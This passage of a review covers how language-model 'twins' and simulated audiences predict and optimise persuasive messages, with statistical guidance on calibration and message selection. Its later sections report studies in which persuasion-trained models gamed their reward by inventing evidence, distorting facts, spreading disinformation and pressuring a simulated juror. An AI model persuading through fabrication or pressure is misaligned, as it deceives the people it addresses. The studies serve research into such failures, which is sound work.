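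This figure is not directly comparable with the funhouse study's lower 0.197, because Bojić and colleagues pooled reactions to many posts, so a model can get part of its score by identifying which posts most people like. Knowing more about the individual hardly mattered for the two best models, whose accuracy with full profiles was within 0.1 percentage points of their accuracy with demographics alone.

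A simple classifier based on the words in the profiles and posts reached an MCC of 0.36, better than GPT-5.2. It had an advantage because it was trained on real reactions, including some from the same participants, while the language models had none. A team that already has reactions from its audience should try the simple method first, but the classifier can't be trained on just a new post and some profiles.

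GPT-5.2 was right about 71.9% of positively framed posts and 61.1% of negative ones. Bojić and colleagues call this a positivity bias and suggest that people may agree more about positive posts. The name is a little misleading, because GPT-5.2 predicted fewer likes than people gave (about 60% of posts, compared with 70%). But if the pattern holds for health messages, predictions will be least reliable for warnings.

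### How often people agree with themselves

Park and colleagues found more favourable results. Their best twins predicted people's survey answers about 92% as accurately as the people themselves reproduced them two weeks later. A stricter comparison uses the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer as a baseline. The twins closed two thirds of the gap between that baseline and human consistency, which is still much better than the funhouse study would suggest.

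The kind of question probably explains much of the difference. Park and colleagues predicted answers withheld from established surveys, using other answers to those surveys, whereas Peng and colleagues predicted answers on topics the original questionnaire had barely covered. Zhang and Ma's results fit this explanation. When they predicted personality, the most relevant data worked nearly as well as all their data, and demographics worked less well.

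People's inconsistency limits how accurately any twin can predict their answers, but a twin can still match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them. Suppose Maya, the invented smoker, would rate a message 4 on 70% of days and 5 on the rest. Her ratings on two different days would match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a twin that always predicted 4 would be right 70% of the time. No twin could do better without some information about which days she would choose 5.

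People's inconsistency also limits how well a twin's answers can correlate with theirs, as with Maier and colleagues' product ratings. If people's answers on two occasions correlated at 0.5, the limit for a twin would be about 0.71, and the funhouse study's 0.197 would be 28% of that limit. So inconsistency can explain some of the twins' shortfall, but not most of it.

Favourable correlations need another check, because researchers calculate them in two ways. Zhang and Ma found that correlations across people on a single question were mostly below 0.30, and for about half the tasks no better than chance, while correlations across questions within one person were medium to large. Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues' high correlations are also within-person. A model can score well on that measure without any information about the individual. If nearly everyone prefers a clear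 message to a confusing one, a single generic persona will rank the two correctly for nearly everyone. An app that tailors messages needs twins that match their own person's ranking better than they match other people's.

Similar scores from twins and people may not mean the same thing. Psychologists check this by testing for *metric invariance*, which requires each question to be related to the underlying trait equally strongly in both groups. In the first of Zhang and Ma's personality studies, no comparison between twins and people met this standard, and the questions were often more strongly related to the trait among twins. On a scale of perceived message effectiveness (PME) with several questions, twins might similarly give a convincing message high marks on every question, where people would rate it higher on some than on others, so it is worth comparing the answers to each question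 as well as the total score.

### Checks before relying on twins

A team needs real ratings from some of its intended audience to carry out these checks.

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Compare the average rating of each message. | Twins overrate one type of message, such as emotional appeals, more than the others. |
| Compare the spread of ratings. | Nearly all twins give the same rating, and none dislikes the message. |
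| Compare the differences between groups. | Twins within a group almost all agree, or giving every group the overall average works better. |
| For each message, correlate twins' ratings with people's. | The correlation is near zero, although twins rank the messages in roughly the right order. |
| Replace each person's data with demographics, or with someone else's data. | The predictions are about as good as before. |
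| Compare errors by education, income and politics. | Twins are much less accurate for the people the campaign most needs to reach. |
| Ask whether the facts in a message are new. | Twins already know what most people don't. |
| Test messages written after the model's release. | Accuracy is much lower than for older, published messages. |

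## Testing predictions against real persuasion and correcting them with human data

A twin that passes all these checks can predict what someone will answer, but persuasion is a change in that answer. Researchers can check a predicted change only against an experiment in which they randomly choose who sees the message.

To simulate such an experiment, researchers collect the model's answers with and without the message and subtract one average from the other. Suppose simulated Americans average 62 out of 100 in support for a policy after reading an argument for it, and 54 without the argument, so the predicted treatment effect is 8 points. If real people average 56 and 52, the real effect is 4 points. The simulated averages are at least two points too high in both conditions, but subtracting cancels that shared error. A model can therefore misjudge what people think and still predict well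 what will change their minds, provided its averages are too high or too low by about the same amount in both conditions.

### Seventy survey experiments

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues tested such predictions against 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples. The experiments included 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. The researchers gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical respondents, which were personas rather than twins, along with the text that participants had read and the survey questions. They had GPT-4 estimate the answers, then compared these across conditions, as in the example above.

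The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reanalyses the data and reports a correlation of .81 for the 156 comparisons for which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. The correlation was still high for studies not yet published or posted when GPT-4's training data ended, which eases the worry that it had read about the experiments in training. Other, open-weight models also did well.

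GPT-4 predicted the results about as accurately as people's pooled forecasts did. The economist Steve Bickley, who was not part of the team, points out that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone. A campaign can easily do the same by having a few colleagues write down their guesses before they see the model's.

Bickley also notes that accuracy was somewhat higher for white and Republican samples. Pew found that twins were especially error-prone for Republicans, but the two findings may be compatible because Pew compared opinions, while Ashokkumar and colleagues compared changes in opinion. A model could be wrong about Republicans' views and still predict how far an argument will shift them.

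The .81 correlation is less impressive as a guide to choosing messages, because it pools experiments on very different subjects, some with strong treatments and some with weak ones. Telling these apart raises a model's correlation, but a campaign usually has to choose between messages that all argue for the same thing. Megastudies, large experiments that test many treatments against a common outcome, are closer to that task. On 606 effects from 15 megastudies, the correlations were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. Matching experts isn't a demanding standard, since political professionals did no better than the public at predicting which messages persuade.

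### Effects of the wrong size

GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the 2024 working paper that preceded the *Nature* article, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had already found that multiplying every prediction by 0.56 cut the typical error from 10.9 points to 5.3. In the example above, this would reduce the predicted 8 points to 4.5, half a point from the real effect.

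One plausible cause of the exaggeration is that many survey participants skim a message, while a model processes all of it.

Multiplying all the predictions by the same number doesn't change their order, so a team that only wants the best message can ignore the problem. But it matters a great deal to a team planning a trial, because the number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. A trial designed to detect 8 points has only a quarter of the people it needs if the real effect is 4.

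This exaggeration also matters for judging how good the predictions are. Shao and colleagues compared GPT-4's predictions with a forecast that no message has any effect. Despite the correlation of .81, the unadjusted predictions reduced the average squared error by only 10% relative to that forecast. When the researchers rescaled the predictions for each study, using a factor calculated from the other studies, the reduction was 66%, so most of the original error came from exaggerating the effects.

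Always predicting zero effect also does well on the *equivalence test*, a common test of whether a simulation matches reality. It counts a prediction as a match if the 90% interval for its error lies entirely within a chosen margin, which Shao and colleagues set at 0.2 standard deviations. GPT-4's predictions matched in 58 of the 156 comparisons. Predicting zero matched in 72, because many of the real effects were small, and those 72 included 42 of GPT-4's 58 matches.

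In 16 comparisons, GPT-4's prediction passed where a prediction of zero effect failed. Equally noisy predictions that did not respond to the treatments would have done so in only one or two, so GPT-4 was not just guessing. Still, anyone who reads that a simulation "reproduced" an experiment should ask whether the experiment found much of an effect. The size of the human sample also matters. A two-group experiment needs more than about 540 people in each group to confirm a match within 0.1 standard deviations, and adding simulated people cannot make up for having fewer human participants.

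A standard correction such as 0.56 won't suit every model, because some newer ones don't exaggerate effects. Shao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to build twins of participants in two experiments on climate attitudes, based on their answers before treatment. One experiment had told Americans that 79% of their compatriots think people in the US should try to fight global warming. The other had told people in 11 countries how common such views were in their own country. The twins matched people on three of four tests of what they intended to do, such as discuss climate change, though predicting no effect would have matched on all four. On an index of beliefs about social norms, people shifted by 0.351 standard deviations and the twins by only 0.065, so multiplying the twins' shift by 0.56 would have made the prediction worse.

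In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised, and had the models forecast the size of each effect directly, without simulating people. The studies' results first appeared after the models' training data ended, and the models couldn't search the web. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Its average squared error was 47% lower than that of always predicting zero. Real effects rose by 0.86 units for each one-unit rise in its forecasts, so the forecasts were also close to the right size.

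These forecasts are much better calibrated than GPT-4's, but it isn't clear why. The models are newer, the studies concern economic programmes instead of short texts, and forecasting an effect directly may avoid whatever makes simulated people react too strongly. A team testing messages could try both approaches on old experiments to see which suits it. The direct forecasts also came with ranges, which were useful because effects with wider ranges were harder to predict.

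Even errors this small may be too large for choosing between similar messages. Astra's squared errors correspond to a typical error of about 0.15 standard deviations per forecast, and a few papers account for much of it. If the errors for two messages were independent, the predicted difference between the messages would typically be off by about 0.21 standard deviations, roughly as much as two versions of a message differ in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review. But forecasts for two messages on the same subject probably share some error, which would cancel in the comparison and could make it more accurate.

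### Predicting who will respond

The 2024 working paper also found that GPT-4 was weak at predicting how effects *differ* between groups of people, which is less encouraging for anyone who wants to tailor messages. An invented example shows why this matters. The numbers are the points by which each of two messages raises smokers' intention to quit.

| | Light smokers | Heavy smokers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
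| Message A | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Message B | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If half the audience are light smokers and half are heavy smokers, sending everybody message A gains 4 points on average. Sending A to light smokers and B to heavy smokers gains 4.5, half a point more. But a team that gets the difference between the groups backwards, and sends B to light smokers and A to heavy smokers, gains only 2.5. That is 1.5 points less than sending everybody A, and also worse than sending everybody B. A model needs only the right-hand column to find the best single message, but it must get the other two columns right to personalise.

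Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants and found a similar weakness. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. This supports the point only indirectly, because an interaction in a psychology experiment is often between two features of the design, not between a message and a type of reader.

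Noise in the human data may explain part of the weakness. It takes four times as many people to estimate the difference in effect between two halves of a sample as precisely as the overall effect. If that difference is half the size of the overall effect, detecting it takes sixteen times as many people as detecting the overall effect. Most experiments are far too small for this, so even a perfect model would correlate poorly with the group differences they report.

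Predictions about individuals are even harder to test, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without having read a message. If Maya, the invented smoker, rates a message, researchers can check whether her twin predicted the rating, but no single measurement can show whether it predicted the message's effect on her. Researchers can instead randomly assign everyone to message A or B, then separate the people whose twins had responded better to A from those whose twins had responded better to B. If the twins can predict individual persuasion at all, A's advantage over B should be larger in the first group. Without such a test, a high correlation for average effects is no evidence that twins can help personalise messages.

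Cui and colleagues also give a reason to ignore statistical significance in simulations. GPT-4 produced a significant effect in 71.6% of the cases where the original study had found none. A researcher can make almost any simulated difference significant by running the model more often, so significance mainly reflects the number of simulated people.

### Tests on what people do

Survey experiments measure what people say after reading something, while in field experiments researchers change something in people's lives and record what follows. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used 276 field experiments from economics journals, on subjects including discrimination in hiring, incentives in schools and enrolment in health care. For each of 1,261 conclusions, they gave a GPT model a description of the experiment and had it choose between the real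 finding, its opposite and a statement of no relationship.

It was right 78% of the time. Random guessing among the three options would give 33%, but most published conclusions report an effect, so a model that never chose "no relationship" and guessed the direction at random would be right nearly half the time.

The model was right on almost every attempt for 71% of the conclusions and wrong on almost every attempt for 18%, so getting the same answer repeatedly is no reason to trust it. Many of the failures concerned ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. These failures, and the twins that hardly reacted to a statistic about other people's views, suggest particular caution with messages such as "most people your age don't smoke".

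The most relevant behavioural test for a team that writes messages is in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026). Between 2013 and 2015 the news site Upworthy showed different headlines for the same article to randomly chosen readers and recorded how many clicked. From each of 2,892 of these experiments, Jung and An took one pair of headlines whose click rates clearly differed and had models predict which headline got more clicks.

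| Method | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Small language model (Qwen3-8B), asked | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked | 72.1% |
| Simple classifier using the headlines' meaning | about 75% |
| The same small model, trained on earlier clicks | 86.5% |

Jung and An asked a small model which headline it would click, and it did barely better than chance. After training on the results of earlier experiments, it beat one of the strongest commercial models by 14 points. Even a model less than a tenth as large, after training on clicks, did better than every model they tried without such training.

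The untrained small model's mistakes resemble the gap between messages' ratings and their effects. It tended to pick headlines phrased as questions, but that phrasing lowered clicks. In one pair, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" had a click rate of 1.20%, more than four times the rate of a headline that named Batman and ended in "What gives?". Both the small model and Opus picked the Batman headline. A model that has learned from what people write about good headlines may well reproduce their stated tastes, even though readers who say they dislike clickbait still click on it.

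These percentages make all the methods look better than they are, because the test used the pairs with the clearest winners. The trained models picked the best of all the headlines for an article, about four on average, less than half the time (46% for the one in the table). Some of those misses probably reflect noise in the experiments rather than model errors, because with click rates around 1%, chance sometimes decided which headline had the highest rate.

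Simulating an audience didn't obviously help. A weighted mixture of personas, run on Claude Sonnet, got 71.0% of a subset of 600 pairs right, while Opus got 70.2% when asked once without personas. Jung and An also cite an experiment by Maiorano in which a panel of ten personas ranked Upworthy headlines worse than a single prompt about a generic reader. A team that wants to predict which message does best on average should check that its simulated audience beats asking the model directly.

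Training on behaviour was less successful elsewhere. It raised accuracy by 20 points in predicting likes for short videos, but models with and without this training failed to predict watch time from text. For clicks on news stories, a model that had the reader's history but no training on behaviour did as well as a trained one, which fits Han and colleagues' finding that a person's own history is the most useful information to give a model. The video and news data weren't randomised, unlike the headline tests, so they partly reflect what each platform chose to show each person.

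A click is also weak evidence of persuasion. People click out of curiosity, and a headline that draws a smoker to an article about quitting may have no effect on whether she quits. The method still carries over to health messages. An organisation that has run many of its own randomised tests should train a model on them before it pays for a larger model or more elaborate personas. But few health agencies could match the amount of data from Upworthy, which supplied 4,928 training pairs for one of the simpler methods alone.

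### Three ways to bring in people

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues distinguish three ways of combining simulations with human data. In one, *validate-then-simulate*, a team checks that the model matches people in some cases and then trusts it in similar ones. For example, an agency might find that twins predicted the effects of last year's ten messages, then use the twins to choose among this year's messages.

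This strategy can't guarantee that the errors will stay small when the message or the outcome changes. For example, an agency that had checked Shao and colleagues' twins only against what people intended to do would have approved them, and would then have missed most of the change in beliefs. Hullman and colleagues accept the strategy for exploring ideas but not for confirming that something works.

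In *simulate-then-validate*, the team uses predictions to choose which messages to test on people. A bad prediction can give a weak message a place in the trial or keep a good one out, but it can't make a useless message look effective, because the team measures effectiveness only on people. This method suits most campaigns, which have many drafts and enough money to test a few.

*Statistical calibration* combines human and simulated responses in the final estimate, using the human responses to correct the model. It is the only one of the three that can make a human experiment more precise without assuming the model is right.

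### The corrected estimate

Suppose a health agency has twins of 5,000 smokers. After reading a message, the twins' intention to quit averages 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The agency then picks 100 of the smokers at random, shows them the message and asks the same question. They average 3.6, while their own twins had averaged 4.0. The corrected estimate is the average simulated answer plus the average gap between people and their twins:

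4.1 + (3.6 − 4.0) = 3.7

The twins of the 100 smokers the agency checked averaged 0.4 higher than the smokers themselves, so the agency lowers the average for all 5,000 twins by 0.4, from 4.1 to 3.7. Starting from the smokers' own average of 3.6 gives the same result. Their twins averaged 4.0, compared with 4.1 for all 5,000, which suggests that these smokers happened to be slightly less keen to quit than the audience as a whole, so the agency raises the 3.6 by 0.1.

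Because the 100 smokers are a random sample, their average gap is an unbiased estimate of the average gap for the whole audience. The corrected estimate is therefore right on average even if the twins are very inaccurate, although inaccurate twins make it less precise.

To estimate the message's effect, the agency also needs a comparison group. Suppose another 100 randomly chosen smokers read an unrelated text and average 3.4. Their twins average 3.6 when given that text, and so do all 5,000 twins, so the corrected average is 3.4. The message's estimated effect is then 3.7 − 3.4 = 0.3. The twins alone would have given an estimate of 0.5, and the 200 people alone 0.2.

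van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out this approach for randomised experiments in which researchers have predictions for everyone but real outcomes for only some. They derive several estimators that stay unbiased even in small samples, including one that gives the predictions a different weight in each group, and they provide software that helps researchers choose an estimator and divide the budget between people and predictions.

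### How many people the twins can replace

The estimate above gives the twins' answers full weight, which is often a mistake. The agency can instead multiply every twin's answer by a weight *w* before making the correction. With a weight of one half, the estimate is 3.6 + 0.5 × (4.1 − 4.0) = 3.65. With a weight of zero, the agency ignores the twins and gets 3.6.

The best weight depends on the correlation *r* between people's answers and their own twins' answers. Let *s* be the standard deviation of people's answers, *t* that of the twins' and *n* the number of people. With so many twins that the error in their overall average is negligible, the variance of the corrected estimate is

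(*s*² + *w*²*t*² − 2*wrst*) / *n*

The variance is smallest when *w* = *rs*/*t*, where it equals *s*²(1 − *r*²)/*n*. Without twins it would be *s*²/*n*, so using them multiplies the variance by 1 − *r*². The agency can therefore get the same precision with a human sample 1 − *r*² times as large.

The table shows how many people a study that also uses twins would need to match the precision of a study of 1,000 people alone, if the twins' answers vary as much as people's.

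| Correlation between people and their twins | People needed at full weight | People needed at the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,600 | 960 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 750 |
| 0.8 | 400 | 360 |

A correlation of 0.2 reduces the human sample needed by 4%, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces it by 64%. If twins with a correlation of 0.2 were given full weight, the agency would need 600 extra people to cancel out the noise they add. A team can avoid this by taking the weight from an earlier study. Estimating the weight from the same few people is riskier because it can introduce a small bias.

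The twins Peng and colleagues tested had an average correlation of 0.197, so they would reduce the number of participants needed by about 4%. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, that would mean about 288 people per group instead of 300. Testing all 124 smoking messages to the same standard would take about 35,700 people instead of 37,200, not counting a comparison group. Twins with a correlation of 0.8 would reduce this to about 13,400, which is still far too many for most health agencies.

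This correlation is different from the .81 for GPT-4, which measures how strongly predicted effects correlate with real ones across many experiments. How much twins reduce the number of human participants needed depends on how well they distinguish between people who have read the same message, and a model that predicts effects very well can still do this poorly. If every twin gave the same answer after reading a message, the twins might still predict its average effect perfectly, but the study would need just as many participants.

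A uniform error, such as that of the generous twins, doesn't matter here, because the correction removes it.

The number of twins matters less than how well their answers correlate with real people's. At a correlation of 0.8, using ten times as many simulated people as real ones reduces the human sample needed by 58%, close to the 64% reduction from unlimited simulation. The best ratio depends on cost. If the correlation is 0.5 and a real answer costs a hundred times as much as a simulated one, the formula recommends about six simulated people for each real one.

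The correction also works with predictions that don't come from a language model. In the Hopkins panel, the average of seven earlier ratings should correlate at about 0.62 with a smoker's next rating, which would reduce the sample needed to estimate a message's average rating by about 38%. In a randomised test of persuasion, asking people about their intention to quit before they read anything would probably reduce the sample more than most twins would, and it adds only one question. A fair test of a twin would measure how much further it reduces the sample when used alongside that question.

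The human sample must also come from the audience the campaign wants to reach, because the correction only brings the twins' answers closer to those of people like the ones sampled. If those people only rated how persuasive the messages seemed, the corrected twins still predict ratings rather than how much the messages would change people's views or behavior.

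## Selecting and optimising messages with a simulated audience

A team that picks the message with the highest predicted rating relies on twins to predict ratings and on ratings to predict persuasion, but neither prediction is reliable.

### How the two errors combine

Suppose twins correctly predict which of two messages gets the higher average rating 70% of the time, and the higher-rated message is the more effective one 58% of the time, as in O'Keefe's review. The team ends up with the more effective message when both steps are right, and also when both are wrong, because the second mistake then undoes the first. If the errors are independent, the chance of this is

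0.70 × 0.58 + 0.30 × 0.42 = 0.53

Choosing messages by perfectly predicted ratings would be right only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, so this team has little to gain from a twin that predicts ratings more accurately. It would do better with a method that predicted changes in attitude directly, even if that method was right only 60% of the time.

The true figure could be somewhat higher than 53%. If we allow for noise in O'Keefe's trials, ratings might identify the better message 62% to 71% of the time, which would put the figure at 55% to 58%. The twins' errors and the ratings' errors may also not be independent. Twins probably order two messages most accurately when one is plainly bad, and ratings are most reliable for the same pairs.

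### What choosing the best of many gains

With more than two drafts, the useful quantity is the *selection gain*, the extra real effect a team gets by choosing the highest-scoring message instead of one at random:

selection gain = validity × spread × expected best score

*Validity* here means the correlation between messages' scores and their real effects. The spread is the standard deviation of those effects. The expected best score is how many standard deviations above the average the highest score is expected to be, and it depends only on the number of drafts.

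The formula assumes that scores and effects follow bell curves. A message that scores one standard deviation above average then beats the average message by the validity times the spread, which is 0.3 points if the validity is 0.3 and the spread is one percentage point. The highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring message should beat a random one by 0.3 × 1 × 2.51, or about 0.75 points.

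| Number of drafts | Expected best score | Gain at validity 0.1 | Gain at validity 0.3 | Gain at validity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 1.62 |

Each additional draft helps less than the one before. At a validity of 0.3, going from 10 drafts to 100 adds 0.29 points, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.22. Doubling the gain from ten drafts would take nearly 600 drafts. For a team with ten drafts, raising the validity from 0.3 to 0.5 would help about as much as writing 90 more.

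Even a validity of 0.3 may be optimistic for twins that predict ratings. Under the same assumptions, a score with that validity orders about 60% of pairs correctly, while the 53% in the example above corresponds to a validity of only 0.1. The top-K test of the smoking-message twins doesn't show whether 0.3 is realistic, because it measured only the gain in ratings.

### Why the winner disappoints

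The message with the highest score usually owes part of its lead to luck. Suppose a team tests 100 messages on 62 people each, using an attitude scale from 0 to 100. The messages' true effects have a standard deviation of one point, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. Random error in each message's average is then about 3.2 points, roughly three times the true spread, and the test has a validity of 0.3. On average, the winner will appear 8.3 points better than a typical message when it is really 0.75 points better.

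Errors that the twins share can cause the same disappointment. If they all overrate politeness, for example, polite messages will fill the top of the ranking. A longer list of drafts is more likely to include one that scores far too high because of such an error. The table's figures for 1,000 drafts therefore assume that scores are as informative at the extreme as they are in the middle, which may not be true.

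A weak predictor can still help a team decide which drafts to test on people. The next table compares ways of using 6,200 participants, excluding a comparison group, when there are 100 drafts and the true spread is one point.

| Plan | Expected gain over a random message |
|---|---|
| Test all 100 messages on 62 people each | 0.75 |
| Pick ten messages at random and test each on 620 people | 1.09 |
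| Test the twins' ten favourites on 620 people each, validity 0.1 | 1.25 |
| Test the twins' ten favourites on 620 people each, validity 0.3 | 1.54 |

Concentrating the participants on ten messages helps even if the team picks those ten blindly, because a test on 620 people is much better at finding the best of them. Twins with a validity of 0.1 add a little to this benefit, and twins with a validity of 0.3 add almost half a point. The winner's measured lead will still be roughly twice its real lead, so a team that wants to know the size of the effect should test the winner again on new people. Correcting the twins' predictions with human data before making the shortlist could also remove a bias towards one kind of message.

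### How much real messages differ

All of these gains are proportional to the spread of the messages' true effects, which is hard to measure because differences between trial results are partly noise. The best evidence comes from *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024), which analysed every test of a candidate video that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran on the commercial platform Swayable during the 2018 and 2020 US elections. The tests covered 617 advertisements in 146 experiments, with more than 500,000 respondents. Each respondent watched either an advertisement or an unrelated public service video, then stated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The researchers used the known sampling error of each result to estimate how much the true effects varied.

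| Elections | Average effect of an advertisement (points) | Spread of true effects (points) | Gain from the best of 100 at validity 0.3 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The spread is about half the average effect, so an advertisement that is 50% better than average is not unusual. The absolute differences are tiny, and smaller still outside a survey. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects the 2018 spread from 1.5 to 1.4 and restates that the team divides survey effects by about 100 to estimate effects in the field. A gain that small matters only to a campaign that reaches a great many voters.

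When Bai and colleagues had people choose the most persuasive of five AI drafts, the chosen messages did 0.94 points better. The best of five drafts is expected to score 1.16 standard deviations above average, so with a validity of 0.5, a gain that large would require the drafts' true effects to have a standard deviation of 1.6 points. That is more than Hewitt and colleagues found in any of the three sets of elections. Opinions on policy may be easier to move than votes, but the real gain was probably smaller than 0.94 points, which is consistent with the wide interval Bai and colleagues reported.

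Hewitt and colleagues also tested whether anyone could have predicted which advertisements would be most persuasive. Assistants coded each advertisement for features that scholars and campaigners consider important, such as its tone, its messenger and whether it cited facts. Of 39 comparisons across elections, only one gave a consistent and significant result. Pushier advertisements made people like the candidate more in both sets of 2020 elections, but didn't reliably win more votes. Features associated with success in 2018 often weren't in 2020. A language model reads the whole script and may detect things that a coding scheme leaves out. But if it relies on general rules about what makes a good advertisement, those rules will probably fail in the same way.

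Because it is so hard to predict which advertisements will persuade people, campaigns can win more votes by testing them on people first. The researchers simulated Senate campaigns that spend $15,000 to produce each advertisement and $2.50 for each test participant, and that win one vote for every $200 of untested advertising. The best strategy was to spend 10% to 13% of the media budget on making and testing alternatives. This increased the votes won by a $1 million campaign by about 30%, from 5,000 to 6,581, and those won by a $5 million campaign by about 60%, from 25,000 to 40,197. These results assume that the advertisements' effects all shrink by the same proportion outside the survey, which researchers have hardly tested. AI drafts and simulated audiences would make it cheaper to produce and test advertisements, which might narrow the gap between rich and poor campaigns, but only if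 the simulated audiences predict real people's responses to some degree.

### Training a model on simulated reactions

Choosing among a model's drafts doesn't change the model, but researchers can also train it on a simulated audience's reactions so that it writes more of what that audience prefers. This training amounts to thousands of rounds of selection by the same simulated audience, so the model can learn to exploit any mistake the audience makes consistently.

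El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Twenty personas simulated by GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of texts, and training favoured the version most of them chose. The gains were modest. The personas preferred the trained model's text to the untrained model's in 50% to 57.5% of comparisons, depending on the model and task.

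One of these gains carried over to people. In 925 comparisons of product descriptions, participants picked the trained model's version 56.2% of the time, and the personas had picked it 55.9% of the time. However, participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy the product, and nobody bought anything, so this result is closer to a rating than to an effect.

El and Zou emphasise the side effects in their abstract, including 188.6% more disinformation on social media. This was a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of one model's posts, while the other model's disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. For the model whose descriptions people compared, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more in 1,024. False claims that rare can't explain much of people's preference. When the researchers replaced the personas' biographies with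 demographic profiles, populist language and misrepresentation still increased on average, but disinformation in election statements did not. There is therefore real but inconsistent evidence that training for approval encourages deception, and the result depends on whom the simulated audience represents.

Studies from 2026 mostly train models for conversation. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that tried to win agreement in 120 invented situations, such as giving medical or financial advice. The model was rewarded for the simulated listener's final decision, for a judge model's opinion of its strategy, and for any increase in the listener's receptiveness after each reply. It won full agreement in 52.5% of conversations. A version trained without the receptiveness reward won 35.8%, and the best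 model without this training, Claude Haiku 4.5, won 25.8%.

The gains persisted with simulated listeners that weren't used in the model's training. The trained model won full agreement from 75% of listeners played by GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% of those played by Claude Haiku 4.5, more than any untrained persuader in the comparison. Liu and colleagues leave open whether it would persuade real people.

Their study also shows that optimising a stand-in for the real goal can fail to achieve that goal. When the researchers doubled the weight on receptiveness, listeners ended up just as receptive, but only 30% of them fully agreed. The model had learned to make listeners feel more open to a proposal without getting them to accept it. A campaign that optimises ratings could easily have the same problem and produce messages that people rate highly but ignore.

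Training a persuader on varied simulated listeners seems to make it more persuasive. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated jurors who depart from ideal reasoning in different ways, for example by clinging to their first impression. Training against a mixture of these jurors produced 2.5% to 12% more belief change than training only against ideal reasoners, even when the listener was GPT-5-mini. In a smaller example, *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) rewarded a system for simulated donations to charity and penalised it when simulated donors went back on their promises. Fewer donors then did so, and donations rose slightly.

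### Invented evidence

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026) reported much larger side effects. The researchers trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each of the 1,221 cases came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count the claims a model made up. A larger model played the juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of three speeches. Training rewarded only the rise in that probability, apart from a small bonus for correct formatting.

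A stubborn juror began at a probability of 10%. Before training, the two main models raised it by 49 and 37 percentage points. After training, both raised it by 86, close to the maximum possible increase of 90. The number of invented claims also rose, from about one per trial to more than six. Nearly every trial against the stubborn juror contained at least one, compared with 73% of trials against a neutral juror. The models also distorted real evidence more often and pressured the juror with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". Nobody had instructed them to do any of this. They also invented more claims when trying to interest a buyer in a house or give a patient nutrition advice, although they had not been trained on these tasks.

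To find out why, the researchers analysed 8,800 conversations, allowing for differences between cases and instructions. Misrepresentation, pressure and false information were among the tactics most strongly associated with changes in the juror's belief, but so were some legitimate tactics, such as logical argument. A reward based only on belief change does not distinguish between the two kinds, so training can reinforce whichever is easier to find.

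Some of the models' fabrication was confusion rather than lying, although a reader who believes a false claim is misled either way. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether particular invented claims were true, models that had trained for longer were more likely to accept the same claims as facts. They were also worse at spotting inventions when they answered in the role of prosecutor.

It is harder to say how people would have reacted. The claims the models invented late in training were easier to recognise as false than the early ones, yet the juror's belief kept rising. The same large model played the juror and checked the speeches for fabrication, so it could identify invented claims when asked to look for them and still be swayed when it wasn't. Human jurors might be more suspicious, but people reading about an unfamiliar subject often can't check what they read either, and few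 try.

The remedies the researchers tested involved a trade-off between reducing bad tactics and improving persuasion. Explaining which tactics were unacceptable, or first training the models on honest examples, helped at the start, but bad tactics increased again as training to change beliefs continued. Penalising each bad tactic cut their number by more than half, but persuasion improved by only about a quarter, compared with at least three quarters under unrestricted training. The best compromise combined the explanations, honest examples from a stronger model and the penalties. Models taught to detect invented claims became almost perfect at it, but the number of bad tactics they used hardly changed.

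### Listeners that fall for repetition

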